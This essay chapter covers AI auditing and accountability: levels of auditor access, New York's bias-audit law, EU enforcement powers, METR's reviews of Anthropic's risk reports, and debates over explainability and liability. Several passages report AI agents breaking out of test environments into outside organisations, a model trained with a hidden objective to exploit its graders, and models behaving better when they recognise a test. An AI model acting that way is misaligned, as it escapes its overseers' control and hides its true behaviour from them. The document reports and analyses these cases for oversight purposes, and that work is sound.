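A patient whose tumour a program missed may be able to prove her case from the hospital's error records, but only after she has suffered harm, sued and persuaded a court to order disclosure. Audit rules let someone look at such records earlier. In an audit, someone outside the team that built a system examines it against stated criteria. The criteria usually concern how the system performs and what the developer did, such as how many tumours the program missed in tests and whether anyone tried it on brightly lit pictures. A developer can answer those questions fully even if nobody can explain the model.

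For decades, drug regulators have been able to approve general anaesthetics on the basis of trial results and factory inspections, even though scientists still argue about exactly how these drugs make people unconscious. The difficulty of understanding how an AI system works is therefore a poor reason for not meeting most audit duties. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because auditors want material that developers would rather keep confidential.

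### How much an auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by what the auditor can examine. "Black-box" here describes the auditor's access, so an auditor who can only send queries has black-box access even if the system is a short list of rules.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she might learn about a tumour detector |
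|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs she chooses and the outputs they produce | It misses 6% of the tumours in her test scans |
| Internals ("white-box") | The parameters and internal activity, with freedom to alter or retrain the model | A slight change in brightness is enough to hide a tumour from it |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, test reports, logs and interviews | An engineer reported the problem with bright light in March |

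An auditor can have one kind of access to an AI system without the others. For example, she may read every test report without ever running the model, or have all the parameters without ever meeting an engineer.

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. There are too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor who has to guess will miss failures. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to a picture push the model towards a mistake. She can also retrain the model slightly, which sometimes restores abilities that safety training had only suppressed. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped it. The difference matters because a filter may be much easier to remove.

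Rare failures are a problem even for a patient auditor. Suppose she runs n tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests she can therefore say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. A company whose AI agent runs a million tasks a month could still have nearly 1,000 failures a month. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both, which is exactly what the researchers who fooled LIME and SHAP arranged for their model not to do.

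*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports a later test of different kinds of access to a model with a planted fault. The researchers trained a language model to exploit the known biases of the automated graders used in its training. One of these was a supposed preference for chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing of this had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. The sample is small, and the successful teams had access to both the internals and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It still supports the main argument of Casper and colleagues.

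Auditors can answer some questions just by querying a system, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it tested the police's facial recognition software. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, they need only a table of past results.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on such tables. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

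The auditor's main task is to calculate, for each group,

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, both of which Derek Mobley raised against Workday.

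Few employers have published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not use such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters merely consider the score can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

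New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with its rules on hiring tools. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

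New York City's Local Law 144 is weak because the employer decides whether it needs a bias audit, and a rejected candidate has no way to check that decision. An employer with a bad impact ratio may also conclude that publishing it could lead to a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Opaque models have little to do with these problems, since the audit is easy to carry out.

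### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can demand relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. They must not have sold the company other services in the previous year, and their fee must not depend on the result. If their opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to report what it will change or explain why it won't follow a recommendation.

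The company still chooses its auditor, and the legal duties are vague. A platform has to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or elections, but there is no agreed measure of such risks. An auditor may therefore end up checking that the company followed its own procedures, which is useful but doesn't establish whether those procedures are any good.

The Act therefore also lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This comes closer than most audit rules to requiring an account of a model's reasoning, though a platform can largely meet the requirement by describing what its recommendation system is designed to maximise, what data it uses and how engineers test changes. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. A platform that objects on grounds of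 security or trade secrets must propose another way of providing the data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Documents, logs and source code

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling it. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and signed and dated test reports. A developer can write all of this about a neural network it doesn't fully understand. "General logic" means what the engineers designed the system to do, which they know even if they can't trace how the trained network reached a particular result.

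High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. For most systems the Act leaves the contents of the log fairly open, but for remote biometric identification it lists a minimum, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the match. Developers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a rejected job applicant who learns about the software a year later.

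National inspectors get full access to the documentation and the training and test data where they need it. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. This order makes sense for a neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from its parameters and very little from the code that runs them.

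Little of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The legislators explain in the recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Until these dates, claimants in product liability cases also can't use the AI Act to have a product presumed defective because a log is missing.

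The regulation also changed who has to keep records. Some duties will no longer apply where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and medium-sized companies get some of the allowances that small ones had. Under the recitals, a system meant solely to assist users or optimise performance does not have a "safety function". The maker of an electric bicycle could therefore argue that its motor control only helps the rider pedal and needs no log under the AI Act, even though a malfunction could seriously injure the rider.

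Two changes help auditors. Developers and deployers of many more AI systems may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lack of data on each group was part of the problem in *Bridges*. The regulation also bans AI systems that produce fake intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system whose developer has not taken adequate precautions if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An inspector can establish that an outcome is reproducible by producing it again, without knowing how the model generates the image.

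### The AI Office and the escaped agents

The largest models have their own regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, a date the 2026 regulation didn't postpone. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

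The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) seems to address the concerns Casper and colleagues raised. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, a developer may have to give inspectors access to its source code, the model's parameters and the computers that host the model. Inspectors may also be allowed to examine and change the system's state while they use it, and to have every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The developer must not impose restrictions that substantially hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing.

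The AI Office had an early reason to use its powers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can answer that from its network settings and incident records, even if it understands little about why an agent tried to break out.

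Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the definition describes trials a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these tests were supposed to be isolated.

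The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. A developer could reply that the duty covers only models it eventually sells. This would protect an experimental model that never left the laboratory, but it would be of little use for a fourth incident that Anthropic has since disclosed. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later released.

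In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before formal proceedings open if it finds an apparent violation. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

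A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Staff can call on a panel of outside scientists, which the European Commission says held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model might have reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August because they were assembling material for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in,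 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. To discover that a model had entered a stranger's computer, investigators needed the transcripts to have been kept and had to know where all of them were, but they didn't need to explain the model's reasoning.

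### What METR could conclude

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

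In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk as of July was low. Their reason was mainly that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which will stop holding as models improve. They put much less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

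Some of the limits on their conclusions came from what Anthropic had shared or published, and others from the state of the science.

| Limit | Source | Would more access help? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers could not check the report against transcripts, models or staff | The terms of the review | Yes |
| The public cannot see examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker | Anthropic's redactions | Yes, although publishing them might help someone evade the monitoring |
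| A model may behave better when it recognises a test | The science | Only partly |
| A model may misbehave only in situations that nobody has tried | The science | Only partly |

The second limit is the most troubling for anyone who relies on published reports. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker than the public version did, so the redactions left outsiders with too favourable an impression. Anthropic itself lists the last two limits among the reasons its argument might fail. The reviewers were not confident that the methods involved would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and more documentation would not fix that.

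Reviews with better access have produced more specific findings. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). That section covers models that take over the work of AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews asked different questions, so access can't explain all of the difference between their findings.

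An auditor can also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's previous report, from February, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR thus separated two questions that a company would prefer to combine: whether the model is safe and whether the company has shown that it is.

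METR may not be independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, but the company grants this access voluntarily and can end it.

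METR's published criticism is some evidence that it is independent, since a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a regulator can fine a company that denies it access, while METR could only tell the public.

### American auditors by the end of the year

American developers have so far promised audits without a law requiring them. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

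On this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before anyone has to specify the minimum controls for the companies. Without criteria, an auditor can describe what a company does but can't say whether it is good enough. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and showing it very little, so the contracts matter more than the date. The auditor needs the right to see raw records and talk to staff, and to publish, or at least tell the government, if the company withholds something.

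A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what the company told the public about its secure test environments. A developer that advertises an outside audit and then withholds evidence the auditor needs could face a similar claim.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have a good security argument against handing out a model's parameters, because anyone who copies them has the model and nobody can undo the leak. The argument is much weaker against letting outsiders run tests on the developer's own computers. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them examine and modify the model without being able to copy it. Security doesn't justify withholding most test results, but it may justify not publishing exactly what a monitoring system misses. A regulator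 or an auditor bound by confidentiality can read those details in private.

Inspections create some risk. If the Commission makes a developer switch off its logging, the developer can't learn which weaknesses the inspectors are probing, but it also loses the record that would help it trace a leak. The Commission should keep its own log and have an independent party hold it.

The European rules for general-purpose models deal with trade secrets much as courts do. The Commission's outside experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission considers their security arrangements and recent contracts with AI companies before appointing them. A developer can object to an expert in writing. If the case leads to proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and supply a non-confidential version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material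 as not confidential, which discourages companies from claiming secrecy for everything.

METR's November review took a simpler approach, in which Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers then at least know where the gaps are. This puts almost no burden on the developer and would be a sensible minimum for the new American audits.

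Small businesses can fairly object to the cost of audits. A shop that hires three people a year can't pay for a serious study of a product it rents, and it has too few applicants to produce meaningful figures. It makes more sense for the supplier to pay for one good audit, using results from many customers, than for each customer to pay for a bad one. New York allows employers to share an audit, within limits. The objection is weaker for the companies that build the largest models, which spend far more on training them than an audit would cost.

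For those companies, skilled labour is scarcer than money. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged, at one minute each, would take a person about 153,000 hours, or some 77 working years. Anthropic had Claude read them, and an outside auditor would probably have to use an AI model too, perhaps one from the company under audit. The auditor could test the model by planting transcripts of known break-ins among the rest and counting how many it finds. If it found 95 of 100, she would have measured a 5% miss rate for the kinds of break-in she planted, even though she couldn't fully explain that model's reasoning either.

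## When opacity is a fair reason to ask for less

Opacity may give a company a good reason to object when people ask it to explain a model's decisions, but not when they ask for evidence of safety or for compensation. Only the demand for an explanation requires the company to understand its model. An auditor, for example, can measure how often a model fails even if nobody can say why.

| Demand | What the company has to do | Does it need to understand the model? |
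|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Tell a person what decided her case | Partly, though it can learn a lot by rerunning the model |
| Evidence of safety | Test the system, keep records and let others check them | No |
| Compensation | Pay for the harm | No |

### Nobody can owe the impossible

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If no expert can extract a large network's full reasoning, it is pointless to order a bank to state it and unfair to punish the bank for failing.

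The principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible still allows a duty to avoid getting into that position. The law cannot oblige a driver with failing eyesight to read a distant road sign, but it can oblige her to stop driving. American regulators applied the same reasoning to lenders that could not explain why they refused credit, because a lender that chooses an opaque model is responsible for being unable to explain its decisions.

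This reply is less convincing when the alternatives are bad. Suppose an opaque program detects a heart condition that no readable program and few doctors can find. A hospital that refuses to use it because nobody can explain its results will lose patients it could have saved. A hospital that uses it has also chosen opacity, but for its patients' benefit, and it seems fair to ask that hospital for proof that the program works instead of an explanation of each result. By contrast, a lender that adopts an opaque model to predict defaults slightly better does so mostly for its own profit, while the harm falls on the applicants it refuses.

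A company can pay for harm it doesn't understand, so being unable to explain an AI system is no reason to withhold compensation. If anything, the principle that nobody should have to do the impossible favours the injured person. The cyclist whose motor surged on the cobbles did not choose the neural network and can't explain it either. Requiring her to explain it before she can receive compensation is at least as unfair as requiring the manufacturer to explain it.

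### People cannot fully explain themselves either

Critics of AI may be asking for a kind of transparency that human officials have never provided. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that a loan officer's reasons do not reveal the mental process behind her decision, and that she may be mistaken about it herself. It quotes a researcher who thinks that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though no officer would give that reason in a letter. It also cites a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors.

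Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one can explain behaviour by physics, by design or by beliefs and desires. For example, we can explain why Mary stays in on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should stay at a similar level. An insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They object to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They argue that this rule would keep neural networks out of medicine and finance, while doctors and bankers could still explain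 their decisions in a few sentences.

They do support a right to explanation, but they want the standard to depend on the stakes and not on whether a person or a machine decides. They also concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. AI has improved a lot since 2018, so this exception may matter more than they expected.

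*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max relied on one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, it "believed" that the nose was too high. That explanation is correct but inadequate, because the fault lay in a design that depended on a single sensor. Engineers can change a program far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so they are more responsible for what the program does.

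They also describe "proper" black boxes, for which nobody can give an explanation in terms of beliefs. Suppose that a network recognises dogs in photographs partly by calculating

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. This quantity doesn't correspond to legs, fur or anything else people have a word for. Software might offer an approximate translation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful.

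The reply is more convincing for safety investigations than for explaining decisions to the people they affect. An accident investigator needs to know how many sensors the software used, but someone refused a loan would learn little from the equivalent facts about a credit model. A few true sentences about what would have changed the result would be more useful to her. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore roughly right about what she should receive, and the European judges in CK's case suggested something similar.

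But the fact that human decisions are also opaque is a poor reason to skip a test that can be run on a model. A bank can run the same file through a model a thousand times and change only the postcode, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a note that people have a right to privacy that machines lack, so inspecting a model thoroughly wrongs nobody in the way that inspecting an official might. The comparison with people also doesn't reduce what a company should pay. If a loan officer breaks the law at work, her employer can be liable even though nobody knows what she was thinking.

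### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Some ethicists conclude that hospitals should be free to use an opaque program if good trials show that it works. They add that convincing theories have hurt patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, and they stopped only after trials showed that the theory was wrong.

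A study of pneumonia patients by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues is a popular counterexample. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld it from asthma patients who survived because of it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see what it had learned about asthma and correct it.

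Defenders of opaque models conclude instead that a hospital should use a model only for the task on which someone has tested it. The network could predict who would die under the usual care, but nobody had shown that it was fit for deciding who should get that care. A trial of the second task would presumably have revealed the danger too, but the readable model let people see it before any patient was at risk, which is an advantage even when trials are possible.

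A drug company can sell a medicine without explaining how it works because it has paid for trials of a stated use. An AI developer that wants the same treatment should compare its program with the doctors it would help or replace, on the kinds of patients they see. It should also repeat at least some of the tests after an update because a model, unlike a pill, can change after approval.

Trials also can't replace reasons when someone wants to contest a decision. A lender whose credit model predicts defaults very well on average may still refuse a woman credit because her file contains another person's debt. The model's test results won't help her find the mistake.

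Whether anyone can catch an error also matters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a hypothetical security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watching the video can see the mistake, but if the same software controls a weapon that fires by itself, there may be no time to correct it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

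### When an explanation does harm

Laws that require explanations can also make decisions worse. In a paper summarised by HealthExec, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues stress that when a separate method explains an opaque model's decisions, the opaque model still makes them. A doctor may therefore trust a result for reasons that had nothing to do with it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll adds in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that systems produce explanations for their wrong answers too, and that people already tend to believe a computer.

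*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Both sides could be right, because the effect depends on how often the program is correct. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right when she accepts a correct suggestion or rejects a wrong one, and wrong otherwise. Suppose also that without explanations, doctors accept 80% of correct suggestions and reject 60% of wrong ones. If explanations make every suggestion more persuasive, doctors might accept 95% of correct suggestions but reject only 30% of wrong ones.

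| Program's own accuracy | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 without explanations | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 780 | 885 |
| 60% | 720 | 690 |

On these invented figures, explanations do more good than harm only if the program is right more than two thirds of the time. Even with the better program, explanations lead doctors to accept 70 of its 100 wrong suggestions instead of 40, so some patients are worse off. A hospital can find out whether explanations help overall by testing doctors with and without them. If they do more harm than good, the hospital has a good reason to leave them out, but no reason to withhold the test results.

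The argument is weaker for explanations given to the person affected. A false explanation may lead a borrower to fix the wrong thing, but without any explanation she can't contest the loan refusal at all.

### Choices that a company can always explain

Kroll thinks that people who call a system inscrutable should look for reasons in the developer's decisions rather than inside the network. Even if nobody can say why a network produced a particular answer, its developer can say what it built the network to do, which alternatives it rejected and why it thought the result good enough to use. A developer that can't answer was careless about its own decisions, however complex the network is.

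One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. The pattern may be real, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could exploit the rule by dressing up. A lender can discover this in testing and reject the model without working out how the network represents clothing. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice". He also rejects the view that developers need only do their best because nobody can foresee what their systems will do. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still have to meet a professional standard.

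His argument works best for a system with a definite purpose. A developer can show that a credit score is good enough for credit decisions, but a general-purpose language model has too many uses for any single test to cover. But the deployer usually has a definite purpose. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications can test it on loan applications.

Kroll also claims that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, by recording enough about each run. That undermines a common excuse for not investigating a chatbot's answer. But a small employer that rents a model can't rerun a version that the supplier has deleted, so in that case the supplier's choice prevents the employer from reproducing the answer.

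His position gives only limited help to a borrower who has been refused a loan. He opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because it diverts attention from how a system treats whole groups. His questions establish why the bank chose its model, but not why the model rejected her application. They work very well when a company withholds evidence of safety, but only partly when it withholds the reasons for a decision.

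The black box excuse sounds plausible even though people made all these choices. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, blame this on a way of talking that presents deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as both magical and extraordinarily accurate. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of its success that "it's still a kind of magic". They argue that this mystery shields the makers from accountability while their systems go on classifying people. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, develop the same criticism, arguing that talk of magic obscures developers' responsibility for the consequences of their technology.

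Campolo and Crawford's argument is about rhetoric, and it doesn't show that the rhetoric has won anyone a lawsuit. Some of the researchers they quote were criticising their own field. When Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, he was complaining that people did not understand why their models worked. Treating such candour as evasion would be a mistake, because companies might then stop admitting what they don't know.

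Still, a claimant can use the conflict between the two halves of the enchanted story. A company that advertises superhuman accuracy should have test results to show, and if it has none, it should not have made the claim.

### Whether explanations move the blame

A company that does provide explanations might use them to avoid responsibility. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can shift blame from developers to the algorithm or to the people it makes decisions about.

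One argument is that people judge one another partly by their reasons for acting, so a program that gives reasons may look as if it meant to do what it did. Blame could also shift to the person affected by the decision. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, the result may seem to have been under her control. If she reapplies a year later and still earns £30,000, people may see the second refusal as her fault, although she had no say in the model or in which explanation she received. A developer could exploit this by picking explanations that emphasise what the applicant failed to do.

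Lima and colleagues support the argument with earlier experiments. In one, people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. In another, people blamed AI described as autonomous about as much as they blamed human agents. These results show that people are willing to blame machines, but not that explanations make them more willing.

Three of the four researchers later tested that step in three studies, published in 2023, with 1,153 participants in total. They examined how much people blamed an AI system, its designers and its users for harm. Whether the system could explain itself did not affect how much participants blamed the AI, its designers or its users. Participants blamed designers and users more when they considered the outcome harmful or unfair, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI.

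This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that explanations turn the algorithm into a scapegoat, at least in short written scenarios. It doesn't settle whether explanations make people blame the borrower, which may be the more serious danger, or what happens to a doctor or loan officer who wrongly overrules an AI system that gave a persuasive explanation. The 2022 paper mostly leaves such users to future work, though it notes that they may take blame that belongs to developers, because they are closest to the harm.

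The risk of misplaced blame is a reason to word explanations carefully, but it doesn't justify withholding them. "We refused your application because our model gives a lot of weight to income" makes it clearer who decided than "The system found your income insufficient." Lima and colleagues also recommend readable models over post-hoc explanations, much as Rudin does, and want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them.

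### Legal protection in exchange for disclosure

Some American lawmakers want to reduce liability for AI developers that reveal more about their systems or get them certified. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. The bill would give certain AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the immunity would cover errors an AI system makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client.

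In return, Lummis's bill would require developers to publish information about their models. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how developers train and specify their models. Lummis denies that it creates "blanket immunity". Her office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would still have to verify what the AI produces and stand behind their advice.

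The bargain addresses a real problem. As Rane's paradox suggests, a developer that tests carefully creates evidence against itself, and protection from lawsuits would make it less afraid to publish its findings. Doctors could also use the published findings to choose better programs.

Disclosure would be much less useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust one particular result. Suppose a developer discloses that its program misses 6% of cases of a certain disease. A doctor uses it properly, has no practical way to check the result, and sends home a patient whose disease it missed. If the doctor's reliance was reasonable, she was not negligent. Under the bill, the patient might not be able to sue the developer either, so patients could go uncompensated even though the disclosure made such cases easier to predict.

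PolicySoup still lists the bill at the committee stage. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

California's SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it. If a certified system harmed someone, the developer would have a rebuttable presumption against liability. In June 2025 the bill was before the Senate Appropriations Committee. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill unless it passed in time.

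The presumptions in the European product liability rules help the claimant, whereas she would have to overcome the one in SB 813. If she can rebut it with the evidence she would have needed anyway, it changes little, because claimants normally have the burden of proof already. If she has to show that the certifier made a mistake, she may need test results and internal records that only the certifier and the developer have.

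In the same analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that immunity generally gives people less reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for. The committee was discussing another bill, and a presumption that a claimant can rebut is weaker than immunity. But the committee's second point applies to both proposals to some degree. The developer gives information to the public or to a certifier, and in return an injured patient, who never agreed to the exchange, loses some or all of her claim.

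It would be fairer to give developers a benefit that doesn't reduce the patient's compensation. Lawmakers could protect a developer that tests and discloses honestly from punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. If they insist on full immunity, they could make protected developers pay into a fund for the people their systems injure. The developer would then have a reason to reveal what it knows, and the patient whose disease the program missed would still be compensated for her losses.
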